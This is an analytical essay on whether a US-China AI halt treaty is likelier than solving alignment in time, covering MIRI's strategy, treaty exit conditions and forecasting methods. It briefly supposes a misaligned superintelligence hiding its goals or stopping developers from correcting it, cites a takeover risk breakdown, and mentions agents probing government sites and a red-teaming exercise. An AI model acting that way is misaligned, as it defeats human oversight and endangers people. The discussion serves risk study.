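# Is a global AI halt likelier than solving alignment in time? How to compare the odds

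## The claim that a halt is likelier than solving alignment, and the reply

Some people fear that companies may build artificial intelligence smarter than humans before anyone knows how to control it, and that humanity could die out as a result. They disagree about strategy. One camp wants governments to stop the work by international agreement. Its members admit that such an agreement is unlikely, but they think it is more likely than researchers learning to make these systems safe before somebody builds one. Their critics reply that a lasting halt is less likely than solving alignment in time.

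Much of the argument has developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the technical problem of alignment for two decades before it began campaigning for a halt.

### Alignment, superintelligence and a halt

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. In a briefing on extinction risk, MIRI (2024) emphasizes the power such a system would have, defining it as AI that could substantially surpass humans in every strategically relevant activity, whether economic, scientific or military.

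Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is hard because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can look at those numbers and tell which behaviours they encode. While a system is less capable than the people who run it, they can usually notice bad behaviour and train it away. A superintelligence with the wrong goal might hide the problem or stop them from fixing it. So alignment has to be solved in time, meaning before anyone builds a system that could permanently disempower humanity if it were misaligned.

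A global halt is an agreement to stop development towards AI smarter than humans. It binds at least the United States and China, and its members enforce it on everyone else. People could keep the AI they already use. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and researchers to work instead on specialised ones for cancer research or safer self-driving cars, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

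Ranking a halt against alignment matters even if both are unlikely, because the people who work on the problem have limited money, staff and access to politicians. Suppose that a successful halt has a 3% chance and alignment in time a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). Disaster would be by far the most likely outcome even if the two numbers were swapped, but the ranking helps people decide where to put their resources. A researcher who spends ten years on the mathematics of alignment can't spend those years briefing senators. MIRI's budget followed its ranking. Technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, but its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, sought support to raise the alarm about the race to superintelligence (MIRI 2025).

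A donor can't decide what to fund from the ranking alone. The donor also needs to know how tractable each problem is, meaning how much progress a given amount of work would produce. If a million dollars would raise the chance of a halt from 3% to 3.1%, and the chance of solving alignment from 1% to 1.3%, the money should go to alignment even though it is the less likely of the two. People in this dispute often treat the likelier outcome as the better one to work on, but that conclusion needs its own argument.

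### How MIRI reversed its ranking

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided that he was completely wrong about this, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment.

For most of the next twenty years, a halt hardly figured in MIRI's plans. MIRI later wrote that it had far more hope in a technical route, because an international agreement seemed so obviously hard to reach and enforce. Solving alignment was also supposed to address proliferation, since somebody would build a powerful AI that did what it was told, and that AI would help deal with the danger of everyone else building one that didn't. Others in the field thought the same way. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes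 fun of colleagues who could imagine building a "god-machine" that remakes the world as a paradise, but who thought it delusional to try coordinating a large number of people.

By April 2022, MIRI had lost hope of solving alignment but had not yet gained any hope of a political halt. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

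MIRI's reversal came during 2023, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained it in a strategy update published in January 2024. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent extinction. Policy efforts also seemed "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew of. Its new top priority was to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that goal, and research would probably rank below both. If governments lacked the political will for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

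Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. One was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find technical solutions in time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build a world-destroying system with few or no new ideas. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. MIRI also thought that most alignment researchers were not working on the core difficulties.

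The other reason was that the public had listened. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), an article that Yudkowsky wrote for *TIME* in March 2023 was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

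The pessimism about alignment has support from people who have not given up on it. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress toward one was not clearly on track. The evidence for political hope was much weaker. Page views and a senator's question show that people will listen to a warning, but not that two rival powers would give up a technology that each may think decisive. MIRI was also judging its own campaign, though it claimed only "moderate success". It gave no probability for either outcome, so a reader of the update cannot tell whether MIRI thought the halt was slightly less hopeless than alignment or ten times less.

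Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought its greater advantage over the longer run lay in research. She wanted more empirical work, and more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers in the AI companies and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years.

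Her doubt about the timing of a halt has held up. In September 2026 Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, described the political momentum behind one as favourably as he could in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He cited a bill that the British MP Alex Sobel had introduced that month and American legislation that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced. That is more than existed in 2023, but neither proposal is law yet, and there is no treaty.

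### The *TIME* article and the book

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023) appeared in *TIME* nine months before the strategy update and remains the bluntest statement of what MIRI's founder thinks a halt would involve. It answered an open letter that asked AI developers for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, states would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a model. They should also be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. He did not present this as likely, and wrote that if it happened, he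 and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had occurred.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They think humanity is nowhere near able to align such a system, and they propose a treaty under which states would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since drafted such a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Soares had worked on the technical problem for about a decade, and an interview with him in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), presents the book as the point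 where he gave up on a technical solution.

MIRI's public position is now simpler than the one in its strategy update. MIRI says on its website that alignment is not on track and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves it.

### The reply

The critics' best argument is that a halt is harder to keep than to sign. Two governments might sign one after a single frightening incident, if the right leaders happened to be in office. But they and their successors would have to choose to keep it every year, while better training methods let a cheat build a forbidden system with less and less computing power. Yudkowsky's ceiling on computing power for training would have to keep falling for that reason.

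The halt might also have to last a long time. In the *TIME* article, Yudkowsky estimated that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. If the halt had to last thirty years and, for illustration, had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting would be 0.98 to the 30th power, or about 55%. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, it would be about 21%. The chance of getting a halt that lasts is either figure multiplied by the chance that the United States and China sign an agreement.

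Alignment research does not need the consent of a rival state, whereas a durable halt (one that holds until it is safe to lift) needs every major power to cooperate every year. Several groups can try different ideas for alignment at once, and one success might be enough. A method that works will go on working after a change of government. AI may also help with the research. Kraus argues that near-future systems could be capable enough to contribute useful ideas on alignment and still safe enough to use, with each generation helping to make the next one safer.

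That is a strong argument, but I think it is fair to say that it flatters research. -->

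## Defining the two outcomes so their odds can be compared

The standards in that argument are unequal, because a halt counts only if it lasts, while alignment counts as soon as one group finds a method. Even if a careful company learns to align its own superintelligence, a rival that skips the method can still build a dangerous one. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved once someone has built superintelligent agents, avoided losing control and become able to draw safely on their main abilities. He points out that this could come too late, because another developer's AI might already be out of control, or the successful developer might have too little of the world's power to stop it.

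Advocates of a halt can make the opposite mistake. Good evidence that governments would sign a treaty is very little evidence that their successors would keep it, and no evidence about how the halt would end. A fair comparison follows both routes to the same end point, where nobody has lost control to misaligned AI or is about to.

### The stages of each route

The halt route has three stages. First, governments reach an agreement in time (H). Second, the agreement holds (D), meaning that no member breaks it and no outsider gets around it before the members jointly lift it. Third, the halt ends in a safe exit (E). A halt is durable only if both D and E happen, because members could keep the agreement but jointly lift it before it is safe to do so.

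The other route is solving alignment in time, without a lasting halt (A). A can be compared fairly with the halt only if it requires developers to use the alignment method so widely that no misaligned system takes over.

The chance of a good outcome is then:

P(good outcome) = P(H) P(D|H) P(E|H,D) + [1 − P(H) P(D|H)] P(A|no lasting halt)

The vertical bar means "given that". P(H) is the chance that governments agree to a halt in time, P(D|H) is the chance that the agreement holds once reached, and P(E|H,D) is the chance that a halt that holds ends safely. Their product is the chance that the world gets through safely by way of a halt. The term in square brackets is the chance that there is no lasting halt, either because governments never agree or because their agreement collapses. P(A|no lasting halt) is the chance of timely alignment if there is no lasting halt.

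It is easy to ignore the conditions in these conditional probabilities. To estimate P(D|H), a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the United States and China have already signed, and whose leaders are probably much more frightened of AI than today's are. The objection that "no president would stick to this" is a reason to lower P(H). A forecaster who also uses it to lower P(D|H) has to explain why a president who was willing to sign would later abandon the agreement.

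The difficulty of alignment causes a similar problem. Carlsmith separates how hard the problem turns out to be, which nobody controls, from how competently people respond to it. If experiments keep producing alarming results, governments are more likely to agree to a halt, so alignment is probably harder, on average, in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one. P(A|no lasting halt) could therefore be higher than a forecaster's overall estimate for alignment, and P(E|H,D) could be low even if the halt had helped.

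### What "likelier" can mean

Someone who says that a halt is more likely than solving alignment may only mean that governments are more likely to sign a halt agreement than researchers are to solve alignment without a lasting halt. In symbols, P(H) > P(A | no lasting halt). This version of the claim is the easiest to defend, but signing an agreement is not enough to keep people safe.

A stronger claim is that the whole halt route is more likely to work, meaning that P(H) P(D|H) P(E|H,D) is greater than P(A|no lasting halt). This is the most natural reading of MIRI's strategy update, because it compared plans by their chance to "save us".

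Signing an agreement can be likelier than solving alignment in time even when the whole halt route is less likely. Suppose an agreement has a 10% chance of being signed and timely alignment has a 5% chance (again, both numbers are invented). If a signed agreement has a 50% chance of holding, and one that holds has a 50% chance of ending safely, the whole route has a chance of 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, which is half the chance of alignment. With those odds for the later stages, signing would have to be more than four times as likely as alignment for the halt route to be likelier.

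"Likelier" can also slide into a claim about tractability, namely that extra effort achieves more on a halt than on alignment. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, warns against mixing up the two in an essay on restraining AI development, and the formula makes the difference visible. Write h, d, e and a for the four probabilities, in the order in which they appear above. The formula then simplifies to:

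P(good outcome) = a + hd(e − a)

Raising h by one percentage point adds d(e − a) points to the chance of a good outcome. Raising a by one point adds 1 − hd points, which is nearly a full point if a lasting halt is unlikely. With the invented numbers, a one-point rise in the chance of signing adds less than a quarter as much as a one-point rise in the chance of alignment. Campaigning would therefore be the better use of money only if a given sum raised the chance of signing more than four times as much as it would raise the chance of alignment.

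The short version of the formula also shows that a lasting halt helps only if e is greater than a for an alignment problem of the same difficulty. That is, the world must be more likely to come out of the halt safely than to succeed without one. If a is close to zero, as MIRI's leaders believe, nearly all the chance of a safe outcome comes from the halt. Carlsmith accepts that someone highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades can save humanity should focus on getting one, but he doesn't think people should be that confident.

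### Ways out of a halt

A halt gives people time, and E depends on what they do with it. The most obvious way out of a halt is to solve alignment. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues suggests lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on, and once experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence. It also suggests strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under global monitoring. A public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 calls for broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence.

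If alignment is the exit from a halt, the halt route also depends on solving alignment, only with more time, so it is misleading to treat the two outcomes as rivals. Someone who thinks alignment is possible but slow can consistently give A a tiny chance and E a good one, but someone who thinks alignment is impossible can do so only if they have another exit in mind.

According to a footnote in MIRI's update, its leaders Yudkowsky and Soares think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather make people smarter, for instance by "uploading" (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to those people. Soares also sees a bureaucratic advantage, because regulators might find it very hard to tell when AI development was safe to resume, whereas human enhancement has far lower risks and clearer criteria for success.

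This exit would take a long time. If the enhancement is biological, scientists have to develop the technique, create the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade. Uploaded minds could work faster and in many copies, but he thinks the technology is still quite far away, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He also doubts that human motives are as reassuring as the plan assumes, because a vastly more capable person would have reasons to seek power too. Anyone who chooses this exit should probably lower their estimate of D, since the agreement would have to hold for longer.

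Carlsmith would rather use the time for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, because human researchers are scarce and slow. The halt would then have to permit systems good enough for the job and the computing power to run them. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on automated research. They argue that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones carry more of the danger the halt is meant to prevent.

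Governments could also decide never to end the halt. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks a permanent ban would be a serious mistake and impossible to enforce forever.

However a halt is meant to end, somebody has to decide when the world has reached that point, and past treaties offer little help. Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None specified criteria for ending the treaty altogether, and they mostly set out what happens when one state wants to leave.

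Finke's main difficulty is that the conditions that best track the danger are hard to verify. Everyone can agree that five years have passed, but the date doesn't show whether AI is safe. A council of experts could assess the actual risk, but governments might not accept its verdict. A technical test could be a compromise, but it becomes less reliable once companies have an incentive to pass it. Finke gives an example in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a guarded AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge was open to anyone, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result would have approved a system with serious weaknesses.

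His own proposal is a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members hadn't agreed on those conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. Any member could withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Terms like these probably make signing easier, which raises P(H). But they also let the halt end without any safety, just because diplomats failed to agree. A forecaster therefore has to assume the same treaty terms when estimating P(H) and P(E|H,D).

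Very strict conditions also carry a risk, because other disasters can happen during the wait. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Over thirty years that adds up to about 3%. On his simple model, which assumes that safe superintelligence would remove those risks, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the early years of a halt would easily meet that threshold, but decades of waiting might not.

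### Forbidding and approving

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" regimes, which only forbid dangerous development, from "green-lighting" regimes, which also approve the next step once developers have shown it is safe. MIRI's proposals lean towards red-lighting, although the draft treaty lists conditions for lifting the ban.

A regime that could approve AI development as well as forbid it would proceed in stages rather than impose a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and the restraints would still apply at the level after that. Carlsmith prefers this partly because he doubts that governments could forbid everything for decades. For example, nobody can reliably check whether another country is secretly improving its algorithms. He also expects more governments to sign up if they have a way to continue development.

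Approval is much harder between countries than within one. An American regulator can read a company's trade secrets and keep them from its competitors. An international body would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would assume that anything it handed over would reach the other. Leaked algorithms would help any secret project, which shortens the time the halt can safely last. So a regime based on approval may have a better chance of a safe exit but a worse chance of holding until then. It could also deter the leading country from joining, since that country would have to give up some of its secrets. Carlsmith concedes that a plain ban may be the only workable start and might still be worth having.

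Even partial success on one route can help the other. A halt that collapsed after five years would fail at D, but it would have given researchers more time, and Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially. The collapse could also leave damage behind, which would lower P(A|no lasting halt). Alignment research that fell short of a solution could still supply the tests that an approving regime needs, or evidence that persuades governments to sign. Research raises a if there is no lasting halt and e if there is one, so a donor who counts only the first effect underestimates its value.

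### What to fix before estimating

A forecaster has to choose a deadline before estimating the odds. Nobody knows when the first system able to disempower humanity will arrive, so the natural deadline is its arrival. But an agreement probably has an earlier deadline than alignment does. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains AI that can automate much of AI research. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes far more intrusive measures. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper from MIRI, examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to. Fixing the deadline prevents a forecaster from counting a treaty that arrives too late to work, or from giving a halt until 2040 and alignment only until 2030.

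The comparison also needs a single definition of dangerous capability. MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* instead treats the ability to do AI research and development as the most worrying capability, because fully automating that work could make progress extremely fast. If a forecaster requires a halt before AI can automate AI research but gives alignment until the first superintelligence, alignment gets extra time. The choice of capability also affects how much a halt must forbid, and therefore how likely governments are to agree to it.

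The forecaster also needs to use the same meaning of "solved" for both routes. Carlsmith requires only safe access to the main benefits of some superintelligent AI. Stricter standards would require methods that work for the most powerful AI physically possible, or a guarantee that nobody ever loses control. A pessimist who demands a permanent guarantee for A but accepts an expert consensus for E makes the halt look better just by how they define the outcomes. An optimist can bias the comparison the other way by counting one company's success as A while requiring the halt to protect everyone.

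Finally, the forecaster has to decide whether survival without superintelligence counts as a success. Carlsmith calls it "costly non-failure", because humanity stays in control but goes without the benefits. Under the current formula, a permanent ban counts as a failure at E, even if everyone survives. A reader who would be content with that outcome should count it as a success, which raises the halt's odds.

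## Methods for estimating the odds of something that has never happened

Neither a global AI halt nor the alignment of a superintelligence has ever happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to look up. They can instead use a formula for events without precedent, compare the event with similar cases, split it into stages, or ask a crowd. All four methods are useful, but a motivated forecaster can get almost any answer from any of them.

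### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* explains that, by his rule, the chance that it fails to rise is 1/(N + 2), or one in ten after eight sunrises. The rule assumes that this chance is the same every day and that, before the first day, every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

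A forecast of a halt needs to cover several years. After n years without a halt, the chance that next year also passes without one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance for the year after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, multiply these fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of getting through m more years without the event is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that it happens at least once is therefore:

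P(at least once in m years) = m/(n + m + 1)

Someone might start counting in 1945, when the atomic bomb gave governments a reason to restrain a technology that could destroy them. That gives 81 years without a halt by 2026, and the chance of one in the next five years is 5/87, or about 6%. Someone else might start in 2023, the year of the open letter calling for a pause. That gives only three years without a halt, and the chance rises to 5/9, or about 56%. No halt has happened in either period, so the estimates differ only because the counts start in different years.

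The usual advice is to start counting years from when the event first became much more likely. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* uses the example of nuclear war, which couldn't happen until two countries had nuclear weapons. For an AI halt, this suggests starting in 2023, because hardly anyone had asked governments for one earlier. But three years is very little evidence, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions built into the rule. With no evidence, the rule gives any event a 50% chance in the first year. On the day of the pause letter, it would have given a halt within five years an 83% chance, which nobody who follows arms control would have believed.

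*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) counts Laplace among the scholars who recognised early on that the rule doesn't apply when background knowledge suggests a different probability.

The choice of time unit also affects the answer. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in ten years. If they count the period as one decade, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 1/3. If they count it as ten separate years, the chance is 10/21, or 48%. The corrected formula for an event that has never happened is t/(T + t), where T is the time observed so far and t is the time ahead. It gives the same answer in any unit, but the answer still depends on the starting date. With this formula, the two estimates for a halt become 5.8% and 62.5%, slightly further apart than before.

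A better fix is to replace the 50% chance for the first year with something believable. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes adding a number M to the denominator. After n years without a halt, the chance of one in the next year is then 1/(n + M + 2), and the chance over the next m years is m/(n + m + M + 1). If the first-year chance was 2%, M is 48, and the five-year estimate is about 4% counting from 1945 and 9% counting from 2023. This removes most of the disagreement between the two starting dates. But the 2% is invented, and the estimate depends on it. With a first-year chance of 10%, the estimate counting from 2023 is 29%.

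Even the repaired rule treats the chance as the same every year. Its estimate would not change if American and Chinese negotiators started drafting a treaty tomorrow.

### Reference classes

The natural basis for the 2% is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to show how often this kind of thing happens. Possible reference classes for a halt include arms control treaties, bans on dangerous research and campaigns against profitable industries.

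The forecaster should decide what makes a case similar before looking at how the cases turned out, and then list every case that fits. Failed attempts are hard to find because a proposal dropped inside a foreign ministry may leave only a memo, while a signed treaty leaves an archive. A forecaster who starts from a list of treaties leaves out most of the failed attempts and will get a base rate that is much too high.

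Suppose a forecaster finds 20 proposals for rival powers to give up a weapon, of which four led to an agreement, and 100 campaigns to stop a profitable technology, of which two succeeded. (These counts are invented.) Laplace's rule for events that have happened before is (successes + 1)/(cases + 2), which gives 5/22, or 23%, for the weapons and 3/102, or 3%, for the technologies. Advanced AI belongs in both classes because it is both a potential weapon and a profitable technology, yet a halt looks almost eight times as likely if the forecaster uses the weapons class.

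The best response is to look for cases that share both features, but there may be only one or two of them. Failing that, the forecaster can average the two estimates. A plain average gives 13%, which makes sense for someone who thinks one of the classes is right but has no idea which. Even a small weight on the higher estimate raises the average considerably. A forecaster who is 80% sure that the campaigns are the better comparison still gets about 7%, more than twice the rate for the campaigns alone. Anyone who dismisses a halt as a 3% chance therefore has to be very confident that the weapons cases are irrelevant.

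A forecaster can also rely on a class for too long after better evidence arrives. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver and his team at FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. They compared him to earlier candidates such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, Fortune (2016) reported, and in early January 2016 Silver still put his chances at only 12% or 13%. After Trump won, Silver wrote that 2% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate (quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky*, 2016).

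Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site at Princeton, was more interested in the data than in which starting number would have been right. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) argued that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond what they showed. A base rate is for use before there is much direct evidence. If governments start spending money on inspectors and giving up chips, a forecaster should give that more weight than the number of weapons treaties that failed in the last century.

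### Multiplying stages

Silver's 2% is also the standard example of a different mistake. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprinted part of the article in which he explained the estimate. He divided the campaign into six stages and expected the party to go to extraordinary lengths to stop Trump if he reached the last one. A 50% chance of surviving each stage would give 1.6% overall, which is close to Silver's estimate.

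Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three-part diagnosis. People forget to estimate the probability of each stage on the assumption that all the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make anything look impossible.

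It is easy to break a halt into many conditions and multiply their probabilities. The American president and the Chinese leadership both have to want one. They have to agree on what to ban, how to inspect data centres and what to do about cheats. The Senate has to consent, chipmakers have to cooperate, other countries have to join, the AI companies have to fail to block it, and all of this has to happen in time. If each of these ten conditions has an 80% chance, which sounds generous, the product is 11%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 0.1%.

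The conditions aren't independent, though, and treating them as if they were can cause a very large error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that some event badly frightens the leaders of both countries. If it does, each of three conditions has an 80% chance of being met. If it doesn't, each has only a 5% chance. Overall, each condition has a 12.5% chance, and a forecaster who multiplies the three chances together gets 0.2%. The right answer is about 5%, because nearly all the chance of a halt comes from the case where the leaders are frightened and all three conditions are likely. Few people would estimate that the chance of the second condition rises to 53% once the first has been met, and that the chance of the third rises to 77% once both have been met.

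The same arithmetic has produced low estimates of catastrophe from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the danger into six premises about what happens by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build capable AI systems that plan strategically | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
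| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but Carlsmith treated the numbers as tentative. His low and high values for the premises gave results ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

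Soares thought that Carlsmith's method, multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, had produced his 5% estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for the three stages of a shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own numbers gave a 77% chance of catastrophe for the three-stage version, then 69% for the six-stage version. Splitting the argument more finely lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was watching for the effect.

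In his report, Carlsmith had already listed the biases that come with multiplying stages, and added that compressing an argument into fewer steps can hide how much it assumes. In his replies to Soares, he says that some events do require many things to happen. Nobody should give high odds to winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He thinks the skill is in finding the steps the argument actually has. If a single factor drives several steps, as the frightening event does in the example above, the forecaster should estimate that factor directly.

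Kaufman also defends the method. When Yudkowsky criticised him for using it on cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional. He notes that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and says this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure each step on thousands of visitors, which nobody can do for a treaty or for superintelligence.

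Soares suggests breaking down the opposite outcome in the same way, which is more useful than avoiding stages altogether. Survival may also need several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. These weren't his own estimates, but the example shows that a forecaster can greatly change the result by choosing which outcome has to meet all the conditions.

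The number of stages affects the comparison between a halt and alignment. The halt route has three stages (governments agree, the agreement holds, and it ends safely), while timely alignment appears as a single probability. A forecaster who answers "about even" every time would give the halt 12.5% and alignment 50%, without knowing anything about either. A fair comparison would split alignment into stages too: researchers find a method, they find it before the deadline, and every developer who could build a dangerous system uses it. Three even chances give alignment 12.5% as well. If MIRI's supporters object when someone multiplies stages to get a low chance of catastrophe, they can't use a long list of unsolved problems to show that alignment has almost no chance.

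### Forecasting platforms and panels

Forecasting platforms combine the guesses of many people. On Metaculus, someone writes a question with a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. Users enter probabilities, and the site publishes a combined forecast. Once the answer is known, the site scores everyone.

The Metaculus question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. In October 2024, its forecasts were 20% for 2030 and 37% for 2040, and they had barely changed by July 2025. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed it in 2025 with an almost identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which asks whether the two countries will sign such a treaty.

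| Question and date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty, October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty, July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty, joint listing of 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown |
| Signed a treaty, December 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Signed a treaty, joint listing of 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

A country usually signs a treaty before it becomes a party to it, so the forecasts for signing should be higher. But the gap is large: in the joint listing, the forecast for a treaty that binds both countries is more than a third lower than the forecast for a signed treaty by 2030. The forecasters may have been thinking of the Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, or different people may have answered the two questions, since each had only about two dozen forecasters.

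None of these numbers is the probability of a halt. A treaty under which both governments only reported their largest training runs would count. A Metaculus question on whether the two countries will agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 is more demanding, but a limit is still weaker than a halt. In June 2026, its 144 forecasters put the probability at 9%.

Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a question closer to MIRI's proposal. In March 2026, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which apparently had nine traders, stood at 23% for a moratorium with serious enforcement by the end of 2033. Metaculus's 9% would grow to about 25% by the same date if the yearly chance stayed constant. So the Manifold traders thought an enforced moratorium about as likely as the Metaculus crowd thought any US-China limit. At least one group is probably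 wrong, and it is more likely to be Manifold's because so few people traded.

Forecasts about pauses by single companies show how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* would resolve yes if a company announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons, for any length of time. The median was 4% in January 2025. Metaculus was at 2.5% by the middle of the year and 0.1% in November, with only weeks left. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied the question and its rules, but its traders gave it 12% in May 2025, almost five times the Metaculus figure from about the same time.

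OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. In August it said that, for two weeks, it had stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it also paused other work in which its most capable models use tools, including training, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The August pause covered one type of training rather than every run above a certain size. The September pause came closer to that, but it depended on what the models could do and whether they used tools, and people could disagree about whether it should count.

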